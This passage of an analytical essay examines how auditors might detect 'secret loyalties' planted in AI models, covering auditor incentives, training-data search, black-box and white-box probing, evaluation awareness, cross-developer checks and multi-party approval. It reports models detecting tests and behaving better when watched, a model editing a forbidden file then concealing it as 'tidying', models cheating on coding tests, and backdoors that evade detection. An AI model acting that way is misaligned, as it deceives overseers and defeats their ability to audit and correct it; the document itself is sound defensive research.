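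On paper, the Commission can demand much of what an AAL-2 auditor needs and some of what an AAL-3 auditor does, but it lacks the continuous presence that AAL-3 requires. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though the scope of this exemption is debatable. The exemption could matter if an internal research model has the loyalty and passes it on, because that model might never reach the market.

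Legal powers improve an auditor's position even when nobody uses them. An executive can refuse a nonprofit's request for a log with little explanation, but refusing the Commission puts the company's European sales at risk. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for private auditors. If a company withholds access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when they cannot obtain the evidence they need. This gives companies a reason to disclose evidence, but it does not help when the auditor never learns that the evidence exists.

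### How leaders weaken an audit without touching a model

An executive may be able to get a favorable audit without falsifying anything, because companies usually choose their auditors, and an auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to please the company. CNA reports that experts worried about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI select them, and that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

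In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that the company could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

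METR's record answers part of this criticism. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It has also published unwelcome conclusions. Its earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support the claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic then gave METR more access, which a company looking for a lenient auditor would not do. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because a company can withdraw voluntary access, and an executive with something to hide would have the strongest reason to do so.

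Leaders also influence what the audit covers. At any time, a developer has many models, including old checkpoints, research models, versions for particular customers and internal tools with few restrictions. Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when auditors examine only the most visible or best-behaved of these and readers take the result to describe the whole company. Suppose the cooking company sells its assistant to the public, supplies a special version to a supermarket chain and uses a third model to write training data for both. If the contract covers only the public assistant, the auditor can truthfully report that it favors no brand. The loyalty may be in the model that writes the training data, and might reach the public assistant with the next update.

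Every auditor also relies on some statements signed by company leaders, because nobody can check everything, but relying on them is dangerous when an outside party could confirm the facts. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. The *Financial Times* reported that its auditor, EY, had for more than three years failed to request account information directly from a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to hold up to €1 billion. An auditor of an AI developer could avoid the same mistake by asking the cloud company, not the developer, how much computing power the developer used.

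### Volkswagen and the value of an independent measurement

Volkswagen passed its audits for years by using software that detected when its cars were being tested. Starting with the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States that turned their pollution controls fully on during the official laboratory test and turned them down on the road. The cars therefore met the legal limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, whenever regulators tested them in the laboratory.

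Engineers at West Virginia University found, almost by accident, that two Volkswagens that met the legal emissions limit in the laboratory far exceeded it on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had asked them to measure what diesel cars emitted in ordinary driving, and they put portable instruments in three of them. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road.

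These independent measurements exposed the gap but did not prove fraud, and Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical problems. California's regulator kept testing, but it took power over sales to get an explanation. US regulators refused to approve the company's next diesel models until it could explain the results, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

AAL-2 auditors check that the model they examined is the one customers use. A check like that would not have caught Volkswagen, because the same car behaved differently in the laboratory and on the road. A secretly loyal model could also change its behavior if it recognized that it was being tested. For a closer equivalent of a road test, auditors could collect the model's answers to ordinary tasks through ordinary customer accounts, without telling the developer which accounts are theirs. The developer would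 then need to explain any systematic difference between those answers and the ones from the official tests.

The engineers had a great advantage over an AI auditor because they knew which gases to measure and the legal limit, and had instruments that others trusted. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty may not know whom the model is loyal to, and has no agreed unit for how much it favors someone. Volkswagen's fraud also lasted through about six years of sales, which would be far too long if a secretly loyal model were helping to build its successors.

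### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Environmental auditing also provides some of the best evidence on auditors' incentives. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, certain polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with that regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left 240 plants, chosen at random, under the existing system. For the other 233 they changed several things together:

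- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent a second team to repeat a random sample of the measurements, about a fifth of them, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year they also paid auditors according to how accurate their reports had been.

The existing system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but according to independent measurements, 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants responded by reducing their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

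This is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid can determine whether an audit is informative. Because the economists made all the changes at once, it is unclear how much each contributed. An AI regulator that copied only the central payment might get a much smaller effect.

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay a levy into a fund that a regulator controls, and Brundage and colleagues already want someone other than the audited company to pay for AAL-3 audits. Random assignment is harder to copy because it needs a pool of qualified auditors, and few organizations can examine a frontier model in depth. If only three were qualified, an executive could prepare for all of them.

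Back-checks are less likely to catch an auditor who does few audits. When a fifth of readings were checked at random, an auditor in Gujarat who falsified ten had about an 89% chance of having at least one repeated by the second team. At the same rate, an AI auditor who writes one report a year on one developer would have a 20% chance of having that report checked. A regulator could compensate by repeating part of every audit, but this would cost more.

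A more basic limit on applying this result to AI is that the auditors in Gujarat could already measure the pollution. They chose to report something else, so better incentives were enough to make them report truthfully. An AI auditor with excellent incentives may look for a secret loyalty and fail to find it. In the evasion argument, d caps the auditors' detection rate, and the reform brings them closer to that cap without raising it. The reform might even prompt new deception, because an executive who faces an honest auditor has more reason to tamper with the evidence than a plant whose auditor would write down any convenient number.

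### When the government is the suspect

Central appointment works only if whoever appoints the auditor wants to know the truth. That condition fails if the suspected principal is the government. A president's office that had asked a developer to make its military models loyal to the president could appoint a friendly auditor or deny security clearances to anyone likely to investigate closely. Moving from AAL-3 to AAL-4 does not necessarily solve this, since Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 would probably need government involvement for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information.

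If the suspect is one part of the government, another part can appoint the auditor. In the United States, inspectors general investigate federal agencies from within, but the president can dismiss many of them. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful, but did not reinstate the eight who had sued. The comptroller general, who leads Congress's audit office, is better protected. The president appoints the comptroller general with the Senate's consent, but the term lasts 15 years and only Congress can end it early. An AI auditor with similar protection could investigate a president's office more safely. The auditor would still need clearances and technical staff, and would offer little protection if the president's faction also controlled Congress.

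If the whole state is suspected, the auditor has to come from outside it. The European Commission is independent of the US government and can examine an American model sold in Europe. But the AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and the version sold in Europe may differ from the one on a classified American network. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AAL-4 audits may need representatives from several jurisdictions. This would make it harder for one government to control the result, although rival states might use the access to spy or make false accusations.

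Nuclear inspections suggest how much access a state might give outsiders. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear facilities, but governments can reject individual inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced ones. The agency lost their expertise, but it could say publicly what Iran had done, and other governments could draw conclusions from that. A state that barred foreign auditors from its military AI would reveal much less, because even states protecting only ordinary military secrets would bar them.

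## Searching the training data and the finished model for a hidden loyalty

An auditor who gets all the access they ask for still has to find the loyalty. They can search the training data for examples that would teach a model to favor someone, give the finished model questions and tasks, and inspect its internals, the numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and producing an answer. An AAL-3 auditor can do all of this, while an AAL-1 auditor can only ask questions. The results apply only to the data and model that the auditor received, so someone still has to show that customers use the same model.

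### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger tested whether an automated reader could find the conversations that had taught their models a loyalty. They mixed these conversations into WildChat, a public collection of real chats, at three levels of dilution, and drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then rated how concerning each one was as training data, from 1 (completely fine) to 5 (very concerning). Its instructions did not mention loyalties or politicians.

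| Share of loyalty conversations in the mixture | Number to expect in a sample of 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, loyalty conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | about 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | about 3 | 3 | 1 |

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* calls data monitoring a primary line of defense. Haiku gave the top rating to between a third and a half of the loyalty conversations, and to two harmless ones in each sample, or about 2%. The counts are far too small to give reliable percentages, so these rates are rough.

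Those rates would be useful even in a much larger dataset. Suppose a company has 10 million training conversations, 50,000 of which teach a loyalty, and the automated reader flags 40% of those and 2% of the rest. It would flag 20,000 loyalty conversations and 199,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. But the auditor doesn't need to find every loyalty conversation, and reading 50 flagged conversations chosen at random would give a 99% chance of seeing at least one.

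That calculation assumes the conversations look alarming, as Lamerton and Roger's did because the model in them encouraged political violence. The conversations that taught the cooking assistant to recommend Olivar would look like decent recipes, so a reader rating them one at a time would have no reason to object. The auditor would need to count across the whole dataset and notice, for example, that Olivar appears in 400 conversations and the best-selling olive oil in 30. A program can list every name that appears unexpectedly often, so the auditor would not have to suspect Olivar in advance. Researchers have also produced tampered data that content filters did not catch.

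Pretraining data is harder to search because there is much more of it. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. If 250 of these documents were hidden among a billion, a random sample of a million would have only a 22% chance of including at least one.

A secret loyalty should be easier to find than a backdoor because it takes more data to train. But an insider might need less data for a frontier model than Lamerton and Roger needed for theirs. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned harmful behavior from small amounts of bad data faster than the smaller ones.

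### Questioning the model

Lamerton and Roger then put themselves in the position of auditors who could only query the models. They used five techniques with prepared prompts, which they call static:

- asking the model directly about its loyalties
- writing the first words of its answer, so that it has to continue from them
- writing the first words of what looks like its private notes
- giving it plain text to continue, without the usual format of a conversation
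- letting it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own

They repeated this at five levels of knowledge. For each model at each level, the table shows the share of 150 answers that revealed the loyalty. Model sizes are in billions of weights.

| What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
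| The condition that activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The principal, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both the principal and the condition | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Petri, an automated auditor that makes up scenarios and holds longer conversations, did no better without the principal's name. At the first three levels, it scored the loyal models about the same as the original versions, and the loyalty never appeared.

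Knowing the principal helped more than knowing the condition, but the loyalty still appeared in only 3% to 6% of individual answers. Over a whole audit, those answers add up. An auditor who knew the principal and asked the 32-billion-parameter model 150 questions would see the loyalty about nine times. The original models never produced a genuine match, so nine matches would be strong evidence if the auditor could recognize them.

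True confessions are hard to recognize because models under this kind of pressure often make up hidden objectives. An automated judge flagged 106 answers across all the models, but Lamerton and Roger checked them by hand and found that only 71 revealed the real loyalty. They could tell the difference because they had designed the loyalty themselves. A real auditor would have 106 confessions, many of them contradictory, and no known loyalty to compare them with.

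The experiment has other limits. The true rate could be about 2% and still produce nothing in 150 answers. Lamerton and Roger tested one kind of loyalty, to one politician, in models much smaller than frontier models. The models' loyalty was also unreliable, so detection was low partly because the loyalty was weak. A better-made loyalty would serve its principal more reliably, which might make it easier for an audit to elicit.

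*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on a wider range of hidden behaviors. The researchers gave each of 56 models one of 14 behaviors, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right.

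With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most effective addition was a second model that wrote many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text, which raised success to 58%. Similar help with starting the suspect model's answers, or with getting it to write the user's messages, raised success to 51–54%.

Some of the models are particularly relevant to loyalties with a private condition, because they gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation. When it made the models write the user's messages, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the condition without anyone having to guess it. The agent then identified the behavior in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another. The same technique revealed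 nothing in Lamerton and Roger's models until the auditor knew the principal, so auditors cannot rely on it, but it takes little enough effort to try on every model.

These success rates overstate how well the agent would do in a real audit. Every model in the benchmark had something hidden in it, so the results do not include a false-alarm rate, and a regulator could not act on a list of ten accusations of which at most one was true. However, the agent was a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do considerably better.

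### Testing one principal at a time

Because knowing the principal helps so much, an auditor could try every plausible principal in turn. Lamerton and Roger's proposal is to pair each candidate with each condition that might activate the loyalty, and to test each pair several times. The number of test conversations, or runs, is:

principals × conditions × runs per pair

Testing 25 principals under 40 conditions, with 20 runs for each pair of principal and condition, takes 20,000 runs. Testing 2,000 principals takes 1.6 million. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical even for a fairly limited range of possibilities. But price may not be the main obstacle. If each run cost $1 (an invented figure), testing 2,000 principals would cost $1.6 million, while an AAL-3 audit already costs several million dollars a year.

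The auditor would also have to repeat the search for each new version of the model. Conditions can combine too, as they did in Lamerton and Roger's models, which responded only when a user both held extreme views and wanted to act on them. Forty conditions make 780 pairs, and testing 2,000 principals against every pair would take 31.2 million runs.

A long search also produces many false leads. Lamerton and Roger found that models with no loyalty sometimes give answers that look loyal. In one test, the original version of their smallest model did so in 14 of 20 conversations, more often than the version they had trained to be loyal. The auditor therefore has to compare each result with those for other principals or for a model known to be clean. When Lamerton and Roger repeated one test with the names of four other politicians, 9 of 50 answers looked loyal to the real principal, compared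 with 2 to 4 of 50 for each of the others.

If an honest model gave a loyal-looking answer in 1% of runs, an auditor who followed up every pair with at least one such answer would have about 180 false leads from the list of 25 principals and about 14,600 from the list of 2,000. Requiring at least four suspicious answers out of 20 would reduce the false leads from the longer list to about three. It would still catch 98% of loyalties that appear in 40% of runs, but only 2% of those that appear in 5% of runs. The 5% rate is realistic, because in Lamerton and Roger's models trained on diluted data, Petri detected the loyalty in 3 of 60 conversations even when given the principal and the condition.

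Banerjee has argued that the list of principals is short, which would make the search much easier. The argument is most convincing for the gravest cases. A principal who hopes to take over a state needs some way to use a loyal model, which limits the candidates to heads of government, military leaders, a few very rich people and the leaders of AI companies. The auditor can also start from the insiders, asking who has enough access to tamper with the model and who could pay or pressure them. Twenty-five names might well cover most of the risk of a coup.

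The list of possible principals is much longer for less dramatic loyalties. Any of several thousand food companies might pay to have a cooking assistant recommend its products, and a model that advises on government contracts could favor any bidder. An insider who learned which names the auditor was testing could also choose a principal not among them. Testing one politician as a stand-in for a whole party would not help much, since a model loyal to one politician need not be loyal to the others.

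Even if Banerjee is right, having only a few principals to test doesn't reduce the number of conditions to test them under. It would still be worth testing the most dangerous principals first, because doing so takes little effort and forces the insider to make a loyalty that the tests don't detect. But a clean result would mean only that tests of these principals under these conditions found nothing unusual.

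### Looking inside the model

White-box methods might find a loyalty without a list of names. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Sheshadri and colleagues note that three found the hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query it.

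This result is a good reason to give auditors more than black-box access, but four teams is a very small sample. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result can't show which mattered more. The hidden objective was also not a loyalty to anyone.

The tools for inspecting a model work on its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each prompt. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to tell two kinds of activations apart, such as those from honest and deceptive answers. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable topic. With steering, researchers alter activations and see how the answers change. An activation oracle is a second model that describes activations in ordinary language.

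AuditBench compared several of these tools, with disappointing results. On the models that were easiest to audit, the tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, which was less than the best black-box tools achieved. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they made the agent slightly worse. Steering models toward honesty reduced overall success from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

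The agent sometimes failed to use the evidence it had. One group of models had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known tests. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about programming competitions, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and never discovered the cheating. With models that were skeptical of AI regulation, the same tool helped the agent succeed in 8 of 16 investigations, up from 1. A human expert or a more capable agent might get more from such clues, so AuditBench probably understates the value of white-box access.

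Comparing two checkpoints may be more promising. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder and colleagues, 2025), as described by Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI agent compared activations from before and after a round of training. The agent identified the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that could only query the model. An auditor of the cooking assistant might learn from such a comparison that the latest round was related to olive oil, and could then test a few brands instead of thousands.

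Comparing the finished model with an earlier checkpoint would work best against an insider who makes a single late change. The auditor needs a checkpoint that is free of the loyalty, and there may not be one if the tampering began in pretraining. Developers also change many things in one round of post-training, so a small addition might be hard to pick out.

Other white-box results come from models that were already misbehaving. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview that gave itself permission to edit a file it was not supposed to change, then removed the evidence and described the removal as harmless tidying. Its activations contradicted this explanation. They contained features for concealment and manipulation, and a tool that puts activations into words described a cleanup to avoid detection.

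In that case the researchers had a suspicious action to examine. An auditor looking for a narrow loyalty may have only ordinary conversations, in which the loyalty is inactive and may leave little trace. Lamerton and Roger note that simple probes have caught models with planted backdoors, but that nobody knows whether this would work on models trained specifically to deceive. They suggest trying white-box methods on their own models, which would be a very useful next experiment. Even full access to the weights does not guarantee success, as the theorem on undetectable backdoors showed for certain simple networks.

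### Models that recognize a test

Both questioning and white-box inspection depend on what the model does while the auditor is watching. In May 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how auditing might become harder. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

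AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarizes the results of its pre-release tests of AI models. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of episodes in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

Auditors may also learn less from a model's written reasoning than they used to. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model AISI had tested before. A model with that ability and a hidden loyalty could work out a biased answer while leaving little for an auditor to read. AISI still expects monitoring to be useful when a harmful behavior takes long reasoning or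 is hard to disguise.

Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task they could complete by cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task measured the behavior of AI agents. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

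*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by OpenAI researchers, compared how six models handled safety warnings in tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 23% of real ones.

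A model's success depended on what it inferred the test was about, while simply telling it that it was in a test made no significant difference. Models that correctly inferred that the test concerned warnings succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23% for those that inferred it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material. This suggests that auditors looking for a loyalty should put more effort into concealing a test's purpose than into concealing that it is a test. However, these models had no loyalty to hide, and a model that did might behave best when it had identified the test's purpose.

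Developers themselves do not know how large the problem is. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic accepts in its risk report that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's readings of the model's internals linked a recognition of being tested to a specific choice the model made. The company offered little or no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done, so an auditor cannot correct for the effect.

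More realistic tests should help, but Infobae reports that OpenAI's models can detect a simulation even when it uses real conversations, if the simulated tools return inconsistent results. It is safer to collect answers through ordinary customer accounts, as the comparison with Volkswagen's road tests suggested. If the auditor uses tasks that customers really bring, nothing in the test is artificial, but those tasks might never activate a narrow loyalty.

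Users noticed during ordinary use that Grok 4 paid unusual attention to Elon Musk, consulting his views. They needed no special access, because Grok displayed its searches and anyone could ask the same questions and compare results. Musk was also the first person a suspicious user would have thought of.

Whatever caused Grok's behavior, the episode shows that the public can be good at detecting broad and visible favoritism. Millions of people try far more prompts than any auditor could. They would have had much more trouble detecting it if the model had reflected Musk's views without searching for them, favored a person nobody suspected, or shown the favoritism to only a few users.

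### Checking one developer's model with another's

A chief executive who controls a company's models, monitors and test results does not control a competitor's model, so auditors can use that model as a check. They can have it investigate the company's models, as Sheshadri and colleagues did when they had Claude examine versions of Meta's Llama. They can also give several developers' models the same tasks and look for one that behaves differently.

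By comparing answers from different companies' assistants, an auditor can look for a hidden loyalty without naming a suspected principal beforehand. Suppose an auditor asks three companies' assistants for 1,000 pesto recipes each. One names the brand Olivar 90 times, and the others name it two and three times. The auditor can then ask the first company why its assistant names Olivar so often. If there is an innocent explanation, such as a licensed cookbook that mentions the brand, the company can point to it in the training data.

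The comparison fails if the same influence has reached all the models. A government could direct several developers at once, and a foreign intelligence service could place people in more than one. Developers also train on much of the same public data, so tampering with a popular website might make every model favor Olivar equally. Some developers train their models on a competitor's outputs. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which traits passed from one model to another through data that looked harmless, so a model trained this way might inherit a loyalty along with the competitor's abilities. An auditor should therefore find out how each model was made before treating its answers as independent.

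A model used as an investigator can also miss evidence because of its safety training. Lamerton and Roger used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether their models' answers were loyal. It repeatedly failed to return a judgment on 271 of about 34,000 answers (less than 1%), apparently because those answers triggered its restrictions on harmful content. However, 83% of the failures came from the conversations designed to activate the loyalty. An auditor who counted a missing judgment as a clean result would therefore lose evidence from the conversations most likely to contain it. Helpful-only versions of the investigator models would avoid this problem, if competitors were willing to provide them.

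Competitors may not be willing to provide a model for the audit, and the company under audit may be just as reluctant to let a competitor's model examine its unreleased work. An auditor could run the investigating model on isolated computers so that neither company learned the other's secrets. It is harder to find a capable enough model, because the most powerful internal models may be well ahead of anything a competitor can offer, and an older model may not detect a subtle strategy.

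The investigating model could itself have a hidden loyalty, to its developer or someone else, and might overlook a loyalty to the same principal or falsely accuse a rival. Using models from several developers, especially in different countries, makes such bias more likely to be noticed. Any accusation should still lead to a search of the training data and logs, so that a person can check whether someone planted the loyalty.

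## Requiring several people to approve a change

Searching the data and the finished model can only find a loyalty after it has been trained in. A developer can also make a loyalty harder to instill by requiring several people to approve any sensitive action, which security engineers call multi-party authorization. The engineer who taught the cooking assistant to recommend Olivar started the training run alone. Multi-party authorization might not have prevented the run, but the resulting model could not have reached customers without colleagues' approval.

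### How one release works

Suppose the cooking company has five approvers and needs signatures from any three of them to release a checkpoint. Engineers call this a 3-of-5 rule, or m-of-n in general. A release goes through these steps:

1. An engineer requests the release and identifies the checkpoint by its hash, a short code that software computes from the weights. Changing even one weight changes the hash. The request also lists the data and training runs behind the checkpoint.
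2. People who did not work on the checkpoint compare that list with the company's computing records, repeat some of the tests and ask about anything unexplained.
3. Each approver who is satisfied signs the hash, using a private key stored on a small hardware device.
4. The release software counts the signatures and recomputes the hash from the weights it is about to load. It goes ahead only if it finds three valid signatures for that exact hash. No employee can copy weights onto the customer servers by hand.
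5. The system records who made the request, who signed and what they had seen, in a log that auditors can check later.

The company also needs an emergency override. If the assistant starts recommending poisonous mushrooms at 3 a.m., the engineer on duty can't wait for three colleagues to approve a fix. That engineer should be able to switch the model off or return to a checkpoint that already has three signatures, but not release a new checkpoint. Every override should alert all five approvers.

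Signing the hash prevents an insider from getting one checkpoint approved and releasing another. Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to keep checking the hash after release, in case someone replaces the weights. But the signatures prove only that three people approved this file. If the training data introduced the loyalty, they may have approved the model without knowing about it, so earlier stages need approval too.

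### Which actions need approval

Banerjee and Aarne propose multi-party authorization for releases, changes to datasets and updates to the filters that screen training data. Forethought recommends that several people review all code used in development, and that different human teams control different stages even when AI could do all the work. Together with system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) and monitoring tools, this gives a fairly short list:

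| Action | What one person could do alone | What the approvers should check |
|---|---|---|
| Changing training data or its filters | Add examples that teach a loyalty | Where the data came from, and what differs from the last approved version |
| Changing training code | Alter which behavior the training rewards | The code and the reason for the change |
| Copying, replacing or releasing weights | Give others a checkpoint that nobody has examined | The hash, and the training runs behind it |
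| Changing a system prompt | Redirect the model within minutes, without any training | The exact wording |
| Changing monitoring tools | Turn off an alarm before doing something else | What the tool would no longer record |
| Changing the list of approvers | Replace people who would refuse | Who wants the change, and why now |

Requiring several people to approve every experiment would be impractical, because researchers retrain models all the time. A company could let them experiment freely on isolated copies and require approval before a result leaves isolation, whether it goes to customers, into shared code or into a model that generates training data for other models.

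### The two-person rule

In the best-known version of this idea, the US military requires at least two authorized people for work on a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. To launch a Minuteman missile, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) announced a two-person rule for its system administrators in June 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor with an administrator's access, had copied many classified files. The agency also planned to cut its administrators by about 90%. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had carried out only part of its reforms. It had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access, and it did not consistently lock its server racks. An auditor of an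 AI developer should therefore check whether the software enforces the rule rather than rely on a written policy.

### Recruiting the approvers

An insider who needs three signatures can try to recruit the approvers or deceive them. A recruited approver knows something is wrong and signs anyway, perhaps for money, out of conviction or under threat. Suppose three particular colleagues must all sign, and each has an independent 20% chance of agreeing. The chance that all three agree is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

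Each person the insider approaches may also report them. If half of those who refuse also report the insider, and the insider gives up after the first refusal, about 50% of attempts end in a report, which is 62 reports for every successful attempt.

Companies rarely require approval from three particular people, because one of them will sometimes be sick or on vacation. A longer list of approvers solves this problem but gives the insider more people to try. The table assumes that each approver is available 90% of the time, and that the insider keeps asking until three agree, someone reports the attempt, or the list runs out.

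| Rule | Enough approvers are available | Insider succeeds if nobody ever reports | Insider succeeds if half of those who refuse report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 73% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| 3 of 10 | over 99.9% | 32% | 3.7% |

With ten approvers, their willingness to report makes more difference than the signatures. It cuts the insider's chance of success from about one in three to less than one in 25, and 96% of attempts end in a report. A company that adds approvers for convenience should make sure that those who refuse a change also report it.

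These figures are invented, and it is optimistic to assume that approvers decide independently. Three approvers who work for the same manager or support the same cause might all agree for the same reason. If whatever persuades one of them always persuades the others, the chance that they all agree is 20%, however many approvers the company requires.

Recruitment may also be easier than it sounds. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, points out that recruiters can hide who they are and what they want. They can fit their story to the employee's beliefs, for example by telling someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast that the plan will slow it down. Intelligence services can also train people before they apply for a job, so an approver may have been working for a foreign state from the start.

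### Deceiving the approvers

A deceived approver signs in good faith, so there is no accomplice who might confess. Failed attempts are also much less risky for the insider, because a rejected change may look like an ordinary mistake and the insider can try something else next month. If a disguised change has a 60% chance of getting past each of three reviewers, again independently, it has a 22% chance of getting past all three. After five such attempts, the chance of at least one success is 70%. A company can reduce that chance by tracking rejected changes and looking for people whose mistakes keep affecting the same sensitive systems.

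The evidence on how well people review code is not encouraging. Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known security flaws (*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, 2013). None of them found all seven, and the more experienced developers did not necessarily do better. Reviewers who know a system well might do better than hired outsiders, but an insider's flaws could be harder to find because, unlike those in the study, they could be designed to deceive reviewers.

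Reviewers at AI developers also face far more code than they used to, now that AI agents write most of it. Suppose agents submit 2,000 changes a day and a careful review takes 15 minutes. Two reviewers for each change would mean 1,000 hours of work a day, or 125 people reviewing full time. If only 2% of the changes affect anything in the table of sensitive actions, and only those need two reviewers, two or three people could do it. But an insider would then try to make a sensitive change look routine, so the rule that sorts the changes needs protection as well.

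AI reviewers can read everything, but one that shares the hidden loyalty might approve the change. Companies can measure how well human and AI reviewers perform by submitting harmless test changes that they should reject. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing data filters the same way, by planting samples the filters should catch. Without such tests, nobody knows whether the 60% in the example should be 10% or 95%.

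Giving reviewers more time helps, but only up to a point. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting staff use new models more widely as agents. The most concerning behavior of Mythos Preview appeared only later, during monitored internal use. That behavior was accidental, and a deliberately hidden loyalty would probably be harder to find in a day.

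### How a change to Grok bypassed review

An approval requirement may not stop an insider who can bypass it. On May 14, 2025, the Grok account on X began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said this person, whom it did not name, had circumvented its review process for prompt changes.

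In response, xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The second remedy matters most, because xAI had already had a warning in February 2025, when Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had made that change without asking for confirmation. If one person could still change the prompt in May, review was probably expected of employees but not enforced.

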